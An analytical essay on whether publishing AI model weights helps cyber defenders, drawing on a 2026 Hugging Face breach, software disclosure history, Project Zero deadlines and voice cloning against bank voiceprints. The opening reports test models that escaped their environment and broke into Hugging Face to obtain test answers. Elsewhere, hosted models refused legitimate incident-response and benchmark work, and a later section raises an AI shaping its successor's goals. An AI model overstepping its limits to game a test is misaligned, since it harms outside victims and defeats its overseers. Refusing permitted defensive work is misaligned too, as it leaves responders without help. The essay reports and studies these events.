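Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used a real attack to improve its defenses. In July 2026, a malicious dataset exploited flaws in the way Hugging Face processes uploads and ran code on one of its machines. The intruder collected credentials there and moved into several internal clusters of computers over a weekend. An AI agent carried out the entire operation in many thousands of actions. Hugging Face used its own AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. They reconstructed the timeline, identified the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity in hours,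 when such work would usually take days. The company then closed the flaws, tightened the controls on its clusters and improved its alarms so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week. An unannounced weekend exercise might have prompted the change to the alarms without an attack.

When it published this account, Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability internally with some safeguards turned off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. One of them was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

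So defenders obtained detailed traces of an AI attacker even though OpenAI was withholding the weights. This is a counterexample to the claim that defenders can't get such knowledge until a model's weights are published. An accidental break-in is a bad way to get it, though, and a test that stayed inside its own network would also have produced a log, without a victim.

Such tests are limited, however, because criminals have different goals from testers. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the security company Sysdig had documented an autonomous ransomware agent, which it named Jadepuffer. Later the same month, Sysdig found a new version that targeted trained AI models on company networks. These models are expensive to replace and may have no backup. Testers might not have thought of that target, and they cannot know what the criminals will change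 next.

### Why the hosted models were not enough

The Hugging Face incident became famous for how the company analysed the log. It first tried leading models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face explained that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.ai had released the month before. Because Hugging Face ran this model on its own machines, the attacker's data and the credentials in the log never left its network. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that a company in the middle of an incident also cannot risk having its account flagged.

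OpenAI confirms part of this account. When its staff contacted Hugging Face, Hugging Face was already containing the attack and using open models to reconstruct it. Hugging Face did not name the providers whose models refused, and its business depends on open models, so some caution about its version is reasonable. But other people with legitimate purposes have met similar refusals. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety nonprofit SaferAI could not finish a hacking benchmark on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 because the model kept refusing. GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks.

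A provider can solve the refusal problem without publishing any weights by lifting the safeguards for customers it has vetted. OpenAI did this for Hugging Face after the breach, through a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. But a company has to join such a programme before an emergency for it to help, and even a trusted customer normally has to send its logs to the provider, so the confidentiality problem remains. In April, three months before it needed this option, Hugging Face had pointed out that downloadable weights have the practical advantage of letting a company keep its logs to itself.

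The AI researcher Andrew Ng, in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, calls the incident a clear example of why open models make cyber defense easier. Delangue argued that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos told reporters that this was overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it did not refuse requests, which would also make it useful to an intruder. Hugging Face wrote that the case was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

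That advice only weakly supports early release. Hugging Face needed a model that could read a log quickly, and it managed with one that SaferAI places a few months behind the best closed models. Defenders evidently benefit from having *some* capable open-weight model, but a readiness condition that applied only to the strongest new models would not necessarily have denied them this one.

### Evidence of which flaws attackers use

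Software contains far more known flaws than anyone can fix. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) finds that the simple strategy of fixing every flaw in a single broad class would mean fixing over 130,000 flaws, or 70% of all those on record. Most organisations could not fix that many. Yet attackers were using less than 4% of known flaws, according to the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Defenders who know which flaws attackers are using can avoid a great deal of work.

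Since November 2021, CISA has published a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, explains in *KEVology* how a flaw gets onto it. The flaw must have an official number and a workable remedy, it must matter to the US government, and CISA must have reliable evidence that somebody has exploited it. A published demonstration is not enough. Each new entry obliges more than a hundred federal agencies to act by a deadline. This is the best case for premise 3, because an observed attack leads all these agencies to act on a specific flaw.

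Organisations fix flaws on the list faster. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) reports that the median time to fix a flaw was 174 days if it was on the list and 621 days if it was not, based on the security company Bitsight's internet scans for vulnerable systems at more than a million organisations. But this comparison exaggerates the effect of the list, because nearly 60% of the listed flaws were critical, the highest grade of severity, compared with 30% of the others, and organisations fix critical flaws sooner whether or not they are listed. Organisations fixed listed flaws 2.6 times as fast as unlisted ones among critical flaws, 1.8 times as fast in the next grade down, and at almost the same speed among flaws of medium severity. SecurityWeek reports much smaller differences from CISA's own figures for the agencies and other organisations enrolled in its programme,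 which fixed listed flaws nine days faster on average, or 36 days faster on systems exposed to the internet.

The list may speed up repairs by informing people or by frightening them. If it works by informing them, a good enough forecast might have the same effect without an attack, but a forecast may not be vivid enough to frighten them. Edwards found that organisations fixed listed flaws 2.5 times as fast if criminals had used them for ransomware. That looks like fear, but ransomware also does a lot of damage, so even a calm manager would hurry to fix those flaws.

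A legal duty to fix flaws seems to help in its own right. Anyone can read the list, but its deadlines bind only federal agencies. Those agencies fixed 63% more of the listed flaws on time than other organisations did, a gap of about 15 percentage points, though both groups presumably had similar reasons to be afraid. The agencies may differ in other ways, but the deadlines are the obvious explanation.

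*Navigating Software Vulnerabilities* (Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein, 2024) followed medium and large US organisations over eighteen years and found that not all of them responded to news of a fix for a severe flaw by installing it. Whether they did depended partly on how much trouble the update would cause, for example whether it was a small change or a major overhaul.

The latest figures also suggest that many organisations know what to fix but can't keep up. Verizon's annual study of data breaches covers more than 13,000 organisations. According to CyberScoop, they completely fixed only 26% of the listed flaws on their systems in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to do so rose from 32 to 43 days. (Verizon's and Bitsight's medians are not comparable because they measure different organisations in different ways.) Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes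 that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted discovery of flaws, so that surge cannot be the cause. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), written for the company that supplied the repair data, says that defenders are working harder than ever and still falling behind. These organisations would learn little from an attack, although it might persuade them to hire more people.

### How late the evidence arrives

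*Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) calls the list "reactive by nature" because it records attacks only after they happen. For recent flaws, the delay is often short. Among the 608 entries for flaws published since 2022, Barracuda's *The KEV gap* (2026) found a median of nine days between a flaw's publication and its listing, but one in ten took more than about ten months.

Defenders often have earlier warnings, too. Beardsley found that widely available attack tools often include a working exploit for a flaw days, weeks or years before CISA lists it. A working exploit proves that an attack is feasible, but not that anyone has carried one out.

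Evidence that attackers have exploited a flaw is also less reliable than it looks. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) examined public records on 3,758 reportedly exploited flaws in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*. Most of the "exploitation dates" were the dates on which a catalogue had listed the flaw. In their first attempt, 40% of the dates came from a source that had recorded the publication of attack code as an attack. After corrections, they found only 59 flaws for which the evidence of exploitation predated the evidence of a fix. Claims about how quickly attackers exploit new flaws, or how much warning defenders get, should therefore come with wide margins of error.

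The US government now relies less on evidence that a flaw has been exploited. In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to rank flaws by four criteria, partly because AI may shorten the time between a fix and the first attacks. The criteria are whether the affected system is exposed to the internet, whether the flaw is on the list of exploited flaws, whether an attacker could automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack would give. Agencies can judge all of these except the second before anyone has attacked. They have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four, according to CyberScoop.

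### Substitutes for attack data

In a red-team exercise, testers attack a system with its owner's permission. If a developer lets testers use a withheld model, they can give defenders samples and a record of the model's methods. Biosecurity researchers have tested DNA screening software in a similar way. An exercise cannot show which victims and weaknesses criminals will prefer, because the testers choose both.

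A developer can also share samples, or the model, with vetted researchers. OpenAI's partners at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist positions and tested whether detectors would catch it. The detectors were not very accurate, but they were good enough to give an expert reasonable suspicion. In 2019, OpenAI expected such sharing, combined with staged release, to become a foundation of responsible publication. But other defenders then depend on what the vetted researchers decide to study and pass on.

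Companies that host models publish misuse reports, which can describe how the abusers they catch operate. A company can learn this by offering a public service, without publishing the model's weights. The reports cover only people who use the service, so they miss anyone who runs a downloaded model. Providers also rarely learn whether an attack succeeded.

A honeypot is a decoy computer that looks valuable but has no legitimate users, so almost anyone who breaks in is an attacker. Defenders can use it to collect traces of attacks and evidence that attackers are using a capability, without losing anything important. But it records only what attackers can already do, so defenders will learn nothing from it about a withheld model if no attacker has that model or an equivalent.

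| What it can supply while the weights are withheld | Samples | Traces | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team exercises | Yes | The model's methods, not the criminals' | No |
| Sharing with vetted researchers | Yes | Some, if they can use the model | No |
| Misuse reports | Yes, once the model is hosted | Some, once the model is hosted | Attempts, but rarely results |
| Decoy systems | Only from existing attackers | Only from existing attackers | Only for existing capabilities |

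Premise 2 is therefore mostly wrong about samples, partly right about traces and largely right about evidence of use. Forecasts can partly make up for a lack of such evidence. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* describes a system that predicts which flaws attackers will exploit, so defenders can act on a flaw before anybody has used it. But the system learns from earlier attacks. If a new model makes it easy to exploit flaws that had been too difficult for most criminals, the predictions may be unreliable in the first weeks, when defenders most need them.

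## How the software disclosure dispute tested the same claim

For decades, security researchers have argued about a similar claim, that software makers fix flaws only once the flaws are public. A researcher who finds a flaw can publish every detail at once (full disclosure), or tell the maker privately and publish after the flaw is fixed or a set deadline passes (coordinated disclosure). Researchers have used both methods long enough to produce some data.

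### The case for publishing and the case against

The best-known defense of full disclosure is Bruce Schneier's 2007 essay *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*. He argues that secrecy protects users only if attackers can't find the flaw on their own and the maker will pay to fix it anyway, and that neither is true. A flaw harms users far more than the maker, so the maker treats it as a public relations problem, which publication makes worse. He recalls that researchers at first reported flaws privately, and companies ignored them or threatened to sue. Researchers then announced that flaws existed without giving details, and companies called the flaws "theoretical". Companies began to fix flaws only when researchers published the full details, and he concludes that "full disclosure is the only reason vendors routinely patch their systems".

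This applies premise 1 to software makers and explains it by an externality. Schneier gives no figures, but his account of announcements made without details suggests that AI developers may create little urgency by announcing that an unreleased model is dangerous if nobody else can check the claim.

Microsoft opposed full disclosure. *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (Schneier, 2001) reports that Scott Culp, who managed the company's security response center, called the practice "information anarchy" and wanted researchers to stop arming hackers. Rescorla argued in 2004 that finding flaws improves software too little to justify disclosing them. *The 3 Dirty Little Secrets of Disclosure*, from the research firm Securosis, concedes that full disclosure clearly helped criminals, since new tools had cut the time between publication and a working attack from months to hours or days. But it also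 argues that without full disclosure, many software makers would hide their flaws and put off the expense of fixing them.

Schneier himself accepts coordinated disclosure, which he calls by its older name, "responsible disclosure", as a compromise. It relies on the threat of publication being almost as good as publication. He thinks it was a good idea, but that it works only as long as full disclosure remains the threat. So even a leading advocate of publishing allows that the incentive to fix flaws can come before publication, provided that software makers believe the threat.

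### Firesheep

The episode that most resembles a release of model weights involved Firesheep, a browser extension. Its developers, Eric Butler and Ian Gallagher, presented it at a security conference in San Diego on 24 October 2010 (Prince, 2010, *Firefox Firesheep Extension Exposes Dangers of Lack of Encryption*). Many websites then encrypted the page where users typed their passwords but not the pages that followed. The site recognised a logged-in user by a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser sent with every request. Anyone on the same open wireless network could copy the cookie and take over the account. Firesheep automated this, so a person with no technical skill could get into a stranger's Facebook or Twitter account.

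Butler and Gallagher (2010) wrote in *Firesheep, a day later* that this kind of attack was "nothing new", and a researcher told Krebs (2010) that people had been discussing it since at least 2003. Despite seven years of discussion, Facebook and Twitter still did not encrypt whole sessions.

Facebook and Twitter moved fairly quickly after Firesheep was released. Facebook let users encrypt their whole session from January 2011, and Twitter followed in March. Twitter made encryption the default in early 2012, and Facebook did so in mid-2013. But some of the work had started before Firesheep. Google had offered full encryption as an option in Gmail since 2008 and made it the default in January 2010, nine months before the release. Facebook said in the week of the release that it was already testing encryption across its site.

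Firesheep therefore fits the claim that defenses improve *faster* after a capability circulates but contradicts the claim that they improve *only* then. Gmail is an imperfect example of preparation, though, because Google announced the change on the day it disclosed that intruders had tried to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. That attack was of a different kind, but it may have sped up Google's decision.

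The defense against Firesheep was also unusually convenient. It was well known, and a website could switch it on for all its users without asking them to do anything. Even so, people who used these sites on open networks were exposed to a point-and-click attack for at least three months.

### The best delay between finding and publishing

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) treats the dispute as a problem of timing. A public body, such as the US coordination center CERT/CC, learns of a flaw and decides how long to keep it secret. The software maker then decides when to release a fix. The maker gains from delay because a rushed fix costs more, and it bears only part of the losses that users suffer in the meantime. Secrecy helps users because fewer attackers know about the flaw, but it hurts them if the maker uses it to delay the fix.

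An invented example shows how a deadline changes the maker's decision. Suppose a fix costs $8.1 million divided by the number of days it takes, so a 180-day fix costs $45,000 and a 90-day fix costs $90,000. While the flaw is secret, attackers who discover it independently cause losses of $1,000 a day. Once it is public, losses rise to $10,000 a day until the fix arrives. The maker bears a quarter of all losses, through lost sales and damage to its reputation.

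| When the flaw becomes public | Day of the fix | Cost of the fix | Losses from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 180 | $45,000 | $180,000 | $225,000 |
| After 90 days | 90 | $90,000 | $90,000 | $180,000 |
| After 30 days | 57 | $142,000 | $300,000 | $442,000 |
| At once | 57 | $142,000 | $570,000 | $712,000 |

On day 90, the maker could save about $1,000 by taking one more day over the fix. If the flaw stays secret, the maker waits, because its quarter share of that day's $1,000 in losses is only $250. If the flaw is due to become public on day 90, the maker's share of the extra day's losses would be $2,500, a quarter of $10,000, so it finishes on time. The prospect of these larger losses halves the time to a fix, and the losses themselves never occur.

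Immediate publication produces the fastest fix but is the worst policy in the table, because it leaves users exposed for 57 days. A 30-day deadline also leaves users exposed, though less badly, because it is too short for the maker to consider it worth meeting. Arora, Telang and Xu likewise conclude that neither permanent secrecy nor instant disclosure is best, and that the public body can make the maker work faster by shortening the period of secrecy.

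Two assumptions in the example matter for AI. The first is that the maker bears at least a tenth of the losses. If it bore less, it would let the 90-day deadline pass. The second is that the maker expects the public body to stick to the deadline. If it expected the body to extend the secrecy indefinitely, it would go back to taking 180 days.

### What publication did to fixes and attacks

Data on real flaws support the first part of this reasoning. *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) summarises an earlier study by Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, which found that early disclosure leads software makers to release fixes sooner. The paper also cites evidence that software companies lose market value when flaws in their products become public, so makers seem to bear some of the cost.

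Their own study examines what attackers do. In their model, an attacker who launches k attacks expects k × n × (1 − θ) of them to succeed, where n is the share of computers that have the flaw and θ is the share whose owners have correctly installed the fix. More attackers learn about the flaw when it is published, but users also take precautions, which lowers n. A fix raises θ, but attackers can study it to learn how the flaw works. Theory alone therefore can't predict whether attacks will rise or fall.

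Researchers counted attempts to exploit 328 randomly chosen flaws on 14 decoy computers, during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. Attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication and then fell rapidly. When a software maker released a fix for an unpublished flaw, attacks spiked, presumably because the fix revealed the flaw before most users had installed it, and then gradually declined. On average, though, flaws with a fix attracted more attacks than unfixed flaws, whether those were secret or published.

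The fall in attacks after publication counts against the case for secrecy, but the evidence for it is limited. Only 38 of the flaws were secret in the first period, and only five in the last. Decoys also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation, and a valuable secret flaw would probably be used in that kind of attack.

A later study, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compares flaws made public through full disclosure with those made public through more limited channels. Full disclosure did not change the total volume of attacks, but the attacks came earlier and reached more potential targets. The effect was stronger when researchers were reporting many flaws, perhaps because attackers choose moments when defenders are busy. Publication evidently makes both attackers and defenders act sooner, which is a reason to have a fix ready before publishing.

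### Project Zero's deadlines

Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws in widely used software, has long used the threat of publication to get them fixed. Google's researchers had earlier spent more than a decade reporting flaws privately and letting the makers choose when to publish. According to Google Project Zero (2019), many fixes took over six months and some never came. Project Zero therefore gives a maker 90 days to release a fix. If the maker does, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. Otherwise it publishes on day 90, unless the maker has committed to releasing a fix within a 14-day grace period, in which case it publishes by day 120 at the latest.

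By 29 July 2025, Project Zero had set this deadline for 2,131 flaws and published 95 of them without a fix, so makers had met the deadline in 95.5% of cases. Of the 1,927 flaws since the grace period began in February 2015, makers fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during the grace period. They also became faster, taking an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021, compared with about 80 three years earlier (Schoen, 2022).

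The latest figures are less good. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list last updated on 3 November 2026, includes 46 reports from 2026 whose 90-day deadlines had passed. Makers had closed 37 of these within 90 days and three more within the following 14, or 87% in total. Of the six still unfixed, one was only two days late, and the other five concerned Google's own Android software and Pixel phones. There are too few reports to conclude that deadlines are becoming less effective, but Google has evidently missed some of its own team's deadlines.

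It is hard to say how much of the success is due to the deadline, because nobody reported a matching set of flaws without one. Schoen warns that Project Zero's reports may get unusually quick treatment, both because of the risk of publication and because makers trust the team's work. Project Zero also understands that some makers have put its reports ahead of reports without a deadline, so part of the gain may have come from delaying other repairs. Two makers that Project Zero doesn't name provide more direct evidence. One responded 40% faster to flaws in the same product over seven years, and the other doubled the frequency of its security updates in response to the policy.

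Even with these doubts, the record contradicts the claim that software makers fix flaws only once the flaws are public. In about nineteen cases out of twenty, the fix came first. A credible publication deadline can give makers a reason to fix a flaw before the dangerous knowledge circulates. Makers believed the deadline in those cases partly because Project Zero published the other 95 flaws unfixed.

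In July 2025, the team began to use that credibility earlier. Willis (2025) announced that Project Zero would name the maker, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, without giving technical details. He wanted to help with flaws in components, such as chips and their drivers, because a supplier's fix can take a long time to reach the companies that use them in their products. Schneier, in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), had "mixed feelings" about the change. Still, it is now harder for companies to dismiss such an announcement as theoretical, because it includes a date on which everyone will be able to check the claim.

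Project Zero argues that publishing the few unfixed flaws does little harm. Its reports usually cover only one step of an attack, and anyone skilled enough to complete the rest could generally have found another flaw. That argument depends on the remaining steps being difficult, and AI models that are good at hacking make them easier.

### From one flaw to a general model

An AI developer could copy this method by announcing the release date of a model's weights in advance. That would make Premise 1 much weaker, since defenders would have a reason to prepare before anyone could download the model. But a software flaw usually has an owner who can fix it, while a general model threatens many parties at once, some of whom have no flaw to fix.

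In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) warned early on against borrowing publication rules from software. They were responding to the dispute over GPT-2, in which both sides had borrowed such rules. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". One of two students who replicated the model objected that OpenAI was waiting several months, when the disclosure of software flaws was often delayed by only about a month.

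"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" lists several conditions that affect whether publishing knowledge helps defenders more than attackers. Publication does less harm if attackers would have got the knowledge anyway or can't use it. It does more good if it brings more people to work on a defense, if a good defense exists, and if that defense is easy to distribute. Software flaws meet most of these conditions. A maker can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own.

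Flaws in locks are harder to fix than flaws in software. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key to the same system. The only complete remedy was to give up the master key, which meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Shevlane and Dafoe think many uses of AI are more like this, because AI can imitate people and so exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no software patch can change people's habit of recognising each other by voice.

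Software that detects AI output is only a partial answer. In experiments with Grover, a fake-news generator, if an attacker first discarded every article the detector caught, the remaining articles were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that in AI, publication will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in software. They leave out the other benefits of publishing research, so their conclusion doesn't settle whether openness is good overall.

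They were writing mainly about text and speech. The lessons of the disclosure dispute apply better to a model that is good at hacking, because it attacks software, where someone is responsible for each flaw and fixes do reach users. The developer can run the withheld model on widely used programs and report each flaw to the software's maker with a deadline. This puts pressure on particular companies while the weights stay private. The number of flaws makes this difficult, since Project Zero set deadlines for about 2,100 in more than ten years and a strong model might find more than that in weeks. Makers could prioritise Project Zero's reports by postponing others, but they can't do that if every report has a deadline.

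Some defenses against a general model require something other than fixing known flaws. *Thoughts on open source AI*, an online essay whose author only half endorses the idea, proposes a rule for all of a model's dangerous capabilities. Before publishing the weights, someone would have to establish what new harms the model makes possible, disclose them, and work with the affected parties until society could withstand them. If the model could write expert phishing emails, for instance, a tool that reliably detected them would first have to be widely available. If it could guide a layperson to a new pathogen, the authorities might have to shut down DNA synthesis companies that don't screen their orders.

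The essay derives this readiness condition from coordinated disclosure but removes the deadline. If a defense takes ten years, the developer has to wait ten years. The essay admits that other parties could then "drag their feet forever", and suggests that governments might fine companies that do too little. One reader commented that, by default, nobody would do the work, which would discourage developers from opening their models at all. Google's experience before Project Zero supports this comment, because its researchers had also reported problems and let others decide how long to take. A company that never wants the model released might even benefit from staying unprepared.

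Restoring the deadline also has a drawback. When Project Zero publishes an unfixed flaw, it usually exposes the users of one product, but a developer that published weights on schedule before the defenses were ready would expose everyone those defenses were meant to protect. A cautious developer would want to postpone, and defenders who expected this would have less reason to hurry. Project Zero has kept its deadlines credible by making only ten exceptions in 2,103 cases. One exception, which lasted 216 days, covered Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in several manufacturers' processors that required fixes from many companies. A general model needs at least as much coordination, so a two-week delay, like Z.ai's in 2026, leaves very little time for it.

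However, the developer may not set the date. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, found that the time a maker takes to fix a flaw depends partly on how many other makers share it. One likely reason is that the first to release a fix reveals the flaw in everyone else's products. Rival AI developers can create similar pressure. If open-weight models continue to trail the best closed ones by six to seven months at hacking, as Barry estimated, defenders already have a rough date, and no single developer can postpone it. But Project Zero's deadlines are effective largely because they single out a company for blame on the day, which a forecast doesn't do.

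A deadline of either kind works only if the people facing it can do something about the threat and would lose enough by not acting. Hospitals can update their computers if they have the money and time. If a capability has no workable defense, a deadline would only set the day when anyone could start using it. *Thoughts on open source AI* accepts that a model with such a capability should stay closed.

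## Whether early exposure to weaker models builds resistance

Some advocates of early release accept that a new model will do some harm, and argue that society should take the harm early, while models are still weak. This is the inoculation argument, and it has four steps:

1. A developer releases a model with a weak version of a dangerous capability.
2. Some people misuse it, but the harm is limited.
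3. People and institutions respond by changing their habits, products and laws.
4. These changes protect them when a stronger version arrives.

If early exposure to weaker models builds resistance, withholding is worse than the objection claims. Besides delaying defense as much as offense, it would leave society to face a strong capability without having practised on a weak one.

### Iterative deployment and the danger of jumps

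OpenAI has made a version of this argument its policy, under the name "iterative deployment". The company releases a series of increasingly capable models and learns from how people use each one. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is better than a sudden one because people, policymakers and institutions have time to understand the technology and put regulation in place "while the stakes are relatively low".

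OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* bases its case for iterative deployment on the forecast that AI progress will be continuous. OpenAI now expects each model to be similar enough to the next that developers can learn from it what to expect, in which case "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If progress came in one great leap, developers would learn little from earlier models about what followed, and could only practise by treating weak models with exaggerated caution. Because OpenAI no longer expects such a leap, it regards its delay in releasing GPT-2 as "outsized caution", although its former head of policy research, Miles Brundage, replied that the staged release was already iterative deployment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*.

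OpenAI uses "deployment" broadly. In 2023, it showed senior policymakers an unreleased prototype that could clone voices, and its *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) counts these demonstrations as part of iterative deployment. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", although it had not released the model to the public.

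The policy also has exceptions. If a model's risks became unacceptable, OpenAI might limit it to trusted users, or release tools the model developed instead of the model. Before sharing weights, developers should consider how a malicious person could modify the model. So a person could accept the policy and still want to withhold a particular model's weights.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post on the blog AI Futures Notes, makes a different argument for early release, based on the gap between the models a company uses internally and those the public can use. Anthropic, for example, began using its model Claude Mythos internally on 24 February and had not released it to the public four months later. The author worries less about misuse than about a takeover by an AI system, or by a few people who control one. A company that uses AI to automate its own research could build a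 much stronger successor while outsiders knew only the older model. Safety tests before the successor's public release might come too late, because the AI that built it would already have shaped its goals. The post tentatively recommends that developers not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use.

A long delay before the public encounters more capable models could also be dangerous. If it ended suddenly, society would face several improvements at once instead of being able to react to each one.

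However, a delay doesn't by itself make the steps between public models larger. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every four months and publishes each one six months late. The public gets the same models in equally small steps, half a year later. A jump occurs if the developer withholds two models and then publishes only the third, or if somebody steals the newest one and publishes it. A readiness condition could cause the first kind of jump by blocking several models in a row until the defenses were in place. The developer could avoid this by publishing the oldest withheld model first and leaving some time before the next.

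The post's author concedes that delaying public release seems good for preventing misuse in the near term, but thinks its effects are unclear over roughly one to five years and "likely but not conclusively bad" in the long term. The author also allows that the best strategy against misuse in the near to medium term might be to keep public models well behind internal ones, so that defenders have as large an advantage as possible. This would be expensive and take discipline, and a later jump could undo the benefit. The author thinks the biggest drawback of public release may be that it helps other companies speed up their AI research.

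The post is about public deployment in general, but the delayed models it discusses are all closed. The benefits it lists, such as greater public awareness and a wider range of defenders, come largely from a hosted service. It also says that biology probably favours attackers more than hacking does, but that developers can more easily train a model to refuse dangerous requests in biology than in hacking without hindering defenders. That reassurance applies only to hosted models, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals.

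### What the medical analogy requires

A vaccine exposes a person to a harmless or weakened form of a germ, and the immune system learns to recognise the dangerous form. Releasing a weak AI model can build resistance in the same way only if four conditions hold.

1. The early dose is survivable. People can bear the harm from the weak model and repair most of it.
2. The later threat resembles the early one. A measles vaccine does not prevent influenza, and an email filter does not stop a telephone scam.
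3. The response lasts. Companies keep the new precautions after the first alarm has passed.
4. The response forms before the stronger version arrives. Vaccines typically take a few weeks to work, while a new law can take years and a better AI model may be only months away.

The vaccination analogy is also imperfect because a doctor vaccinates the person being protected, usually with that person's consent, while releasing a model may harm one group of people and lead to protection for another.

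Even if all four conditions hold, early release is worthwhile only if it produces more protection than a warning would have. Let h be the harm done by the weak version and H the harm the strong version would do to an unprepared society. Let a be the share of H that people prevent if they have been exposed to the weak version, and b the share they prevent if they have only heard a warning. Early release then reduces the total harm only if

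(a − b) × H > h

Suppose the weak version causes losses of 10 million and the strong version would cause 100 million. If exposure to the weak version leads people to prevent 40% of the later losses and a warning alone leads them to prevent 20%, early release saves 20 million more than the warning, at a cost of 10 million. If the warning alone prevents 35%, early release saves only 5 million more, which is less than it costs. Exposure prevents a smaller share of later losses if people's response fades or comes too late, or if the later threat is of a different kind.

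### Voice cloning and the banks

Many banks let customers verify their identity by voice over the phone. Software compares the caller's voice with a stored voiceprint, a mathematical description of how the customer sounds. HSBC UK (2021) reported that its system, which more than 2.8 million customers used, had stopped almost £249 million of attempted fraud in a year.

In late 2022, OpenAI developed Voice Engine, a model that can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. On 29 March 2024, it announced that it had tried the model with a few partners but would not yet release it widely. In *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), OpenAI urged society to prepare, and its first recommendation was to phase out voice authentication for bank accounts.

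Banks had already had a more practical warning, because other companies' cloning tools were in public use. In February 2023, the journalist Joseph Cox recorded five minutes of his own speech, cloned his voice with a free service from ElevenLabs and got into his Lloyds Bank account, according to Biometric Update's *Journalist uses AI voice to break into own bank account*. A Wall Street Journal reporter also fooled a bank. That May, Sherrod Brown, the chairman of the US Senate's banking committee, asked six of the largest American banks what they were doing about the problem, according to Biometric Update's *6 US banks buttonholed on voice biometrics*.

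Several large institutions kept their voiceprints anyway. ValidSoft, which sells voice authentication, rejected OpenAI's advice as "misguided" within two weeks in *Real Human?* (2024). In October 2024, New York's financial regulator recommended that companies avoid authentication by voice, video or text message but added no new requirement, according to Cozen O'Connor's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Cybersecurity Risks Arising from Artificial Intelligence*. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that accepting a voiceprint to move a lot of money was "a crazy thing to still be doing", according to Lichtenberg's *AI's voice mimicking software is so powerful that Sam Altman is terrified* (2025).

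In mid-2026, Chase's *Security as unique as your voice* still told customers that voice identification was available to most of them and would expand to more products. Charles Schwab's *Schwab voice ID Service* invited customers to say "At Schwab, my voice is my password". Fidelity described voiceprints as "a very strong level of security", and Vanguard listed voice verification among its security tools. Some of these web pages may have been outdated, but the British bank Halifax certainly still used voice identification. In *DRN-6253088*, a 2026 decision by the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, a customer complained that Halifax would not let him register for it. The ombudsman rejected the complaint and called the design of the bank's security "primarily a matter for its commercial judgment".

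In *Cloned customer voice beats bank security checks*, the BBC journalist Shari Vahl got through the voice checks at Halifax and Santander by playing a clone of her voice, made from a radio interview, on an ordinary iPad speaker. Halifax assures customers in *Voice ID* that nobody else can use the service on their behalf because each voice is unique. Vahl was calling from her registered telephone number, so a criminal would probably have needed her phone as well.

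Santander told Vahl that it had seen no fraud resulting from voice identification, and that the method was safer than asking customers for information only they should know. The bank may be right, since criminals can steal or guess the answers to security questions. Even a voice check that a cloned voice can pass might be better than what would replace it. OpenAI had an easier decision, because it did not have to find an alternative for millions of callers.

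One large supplier, Amazon, did leave the market. It stopped accepting new customers for its voice authentication service in May 2025 and set May 2026 as the end of support. But a consultant quoted in Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* (2025) blamed the exit on poor management of the product, and Amazon directed its customers to another voice authentication company.

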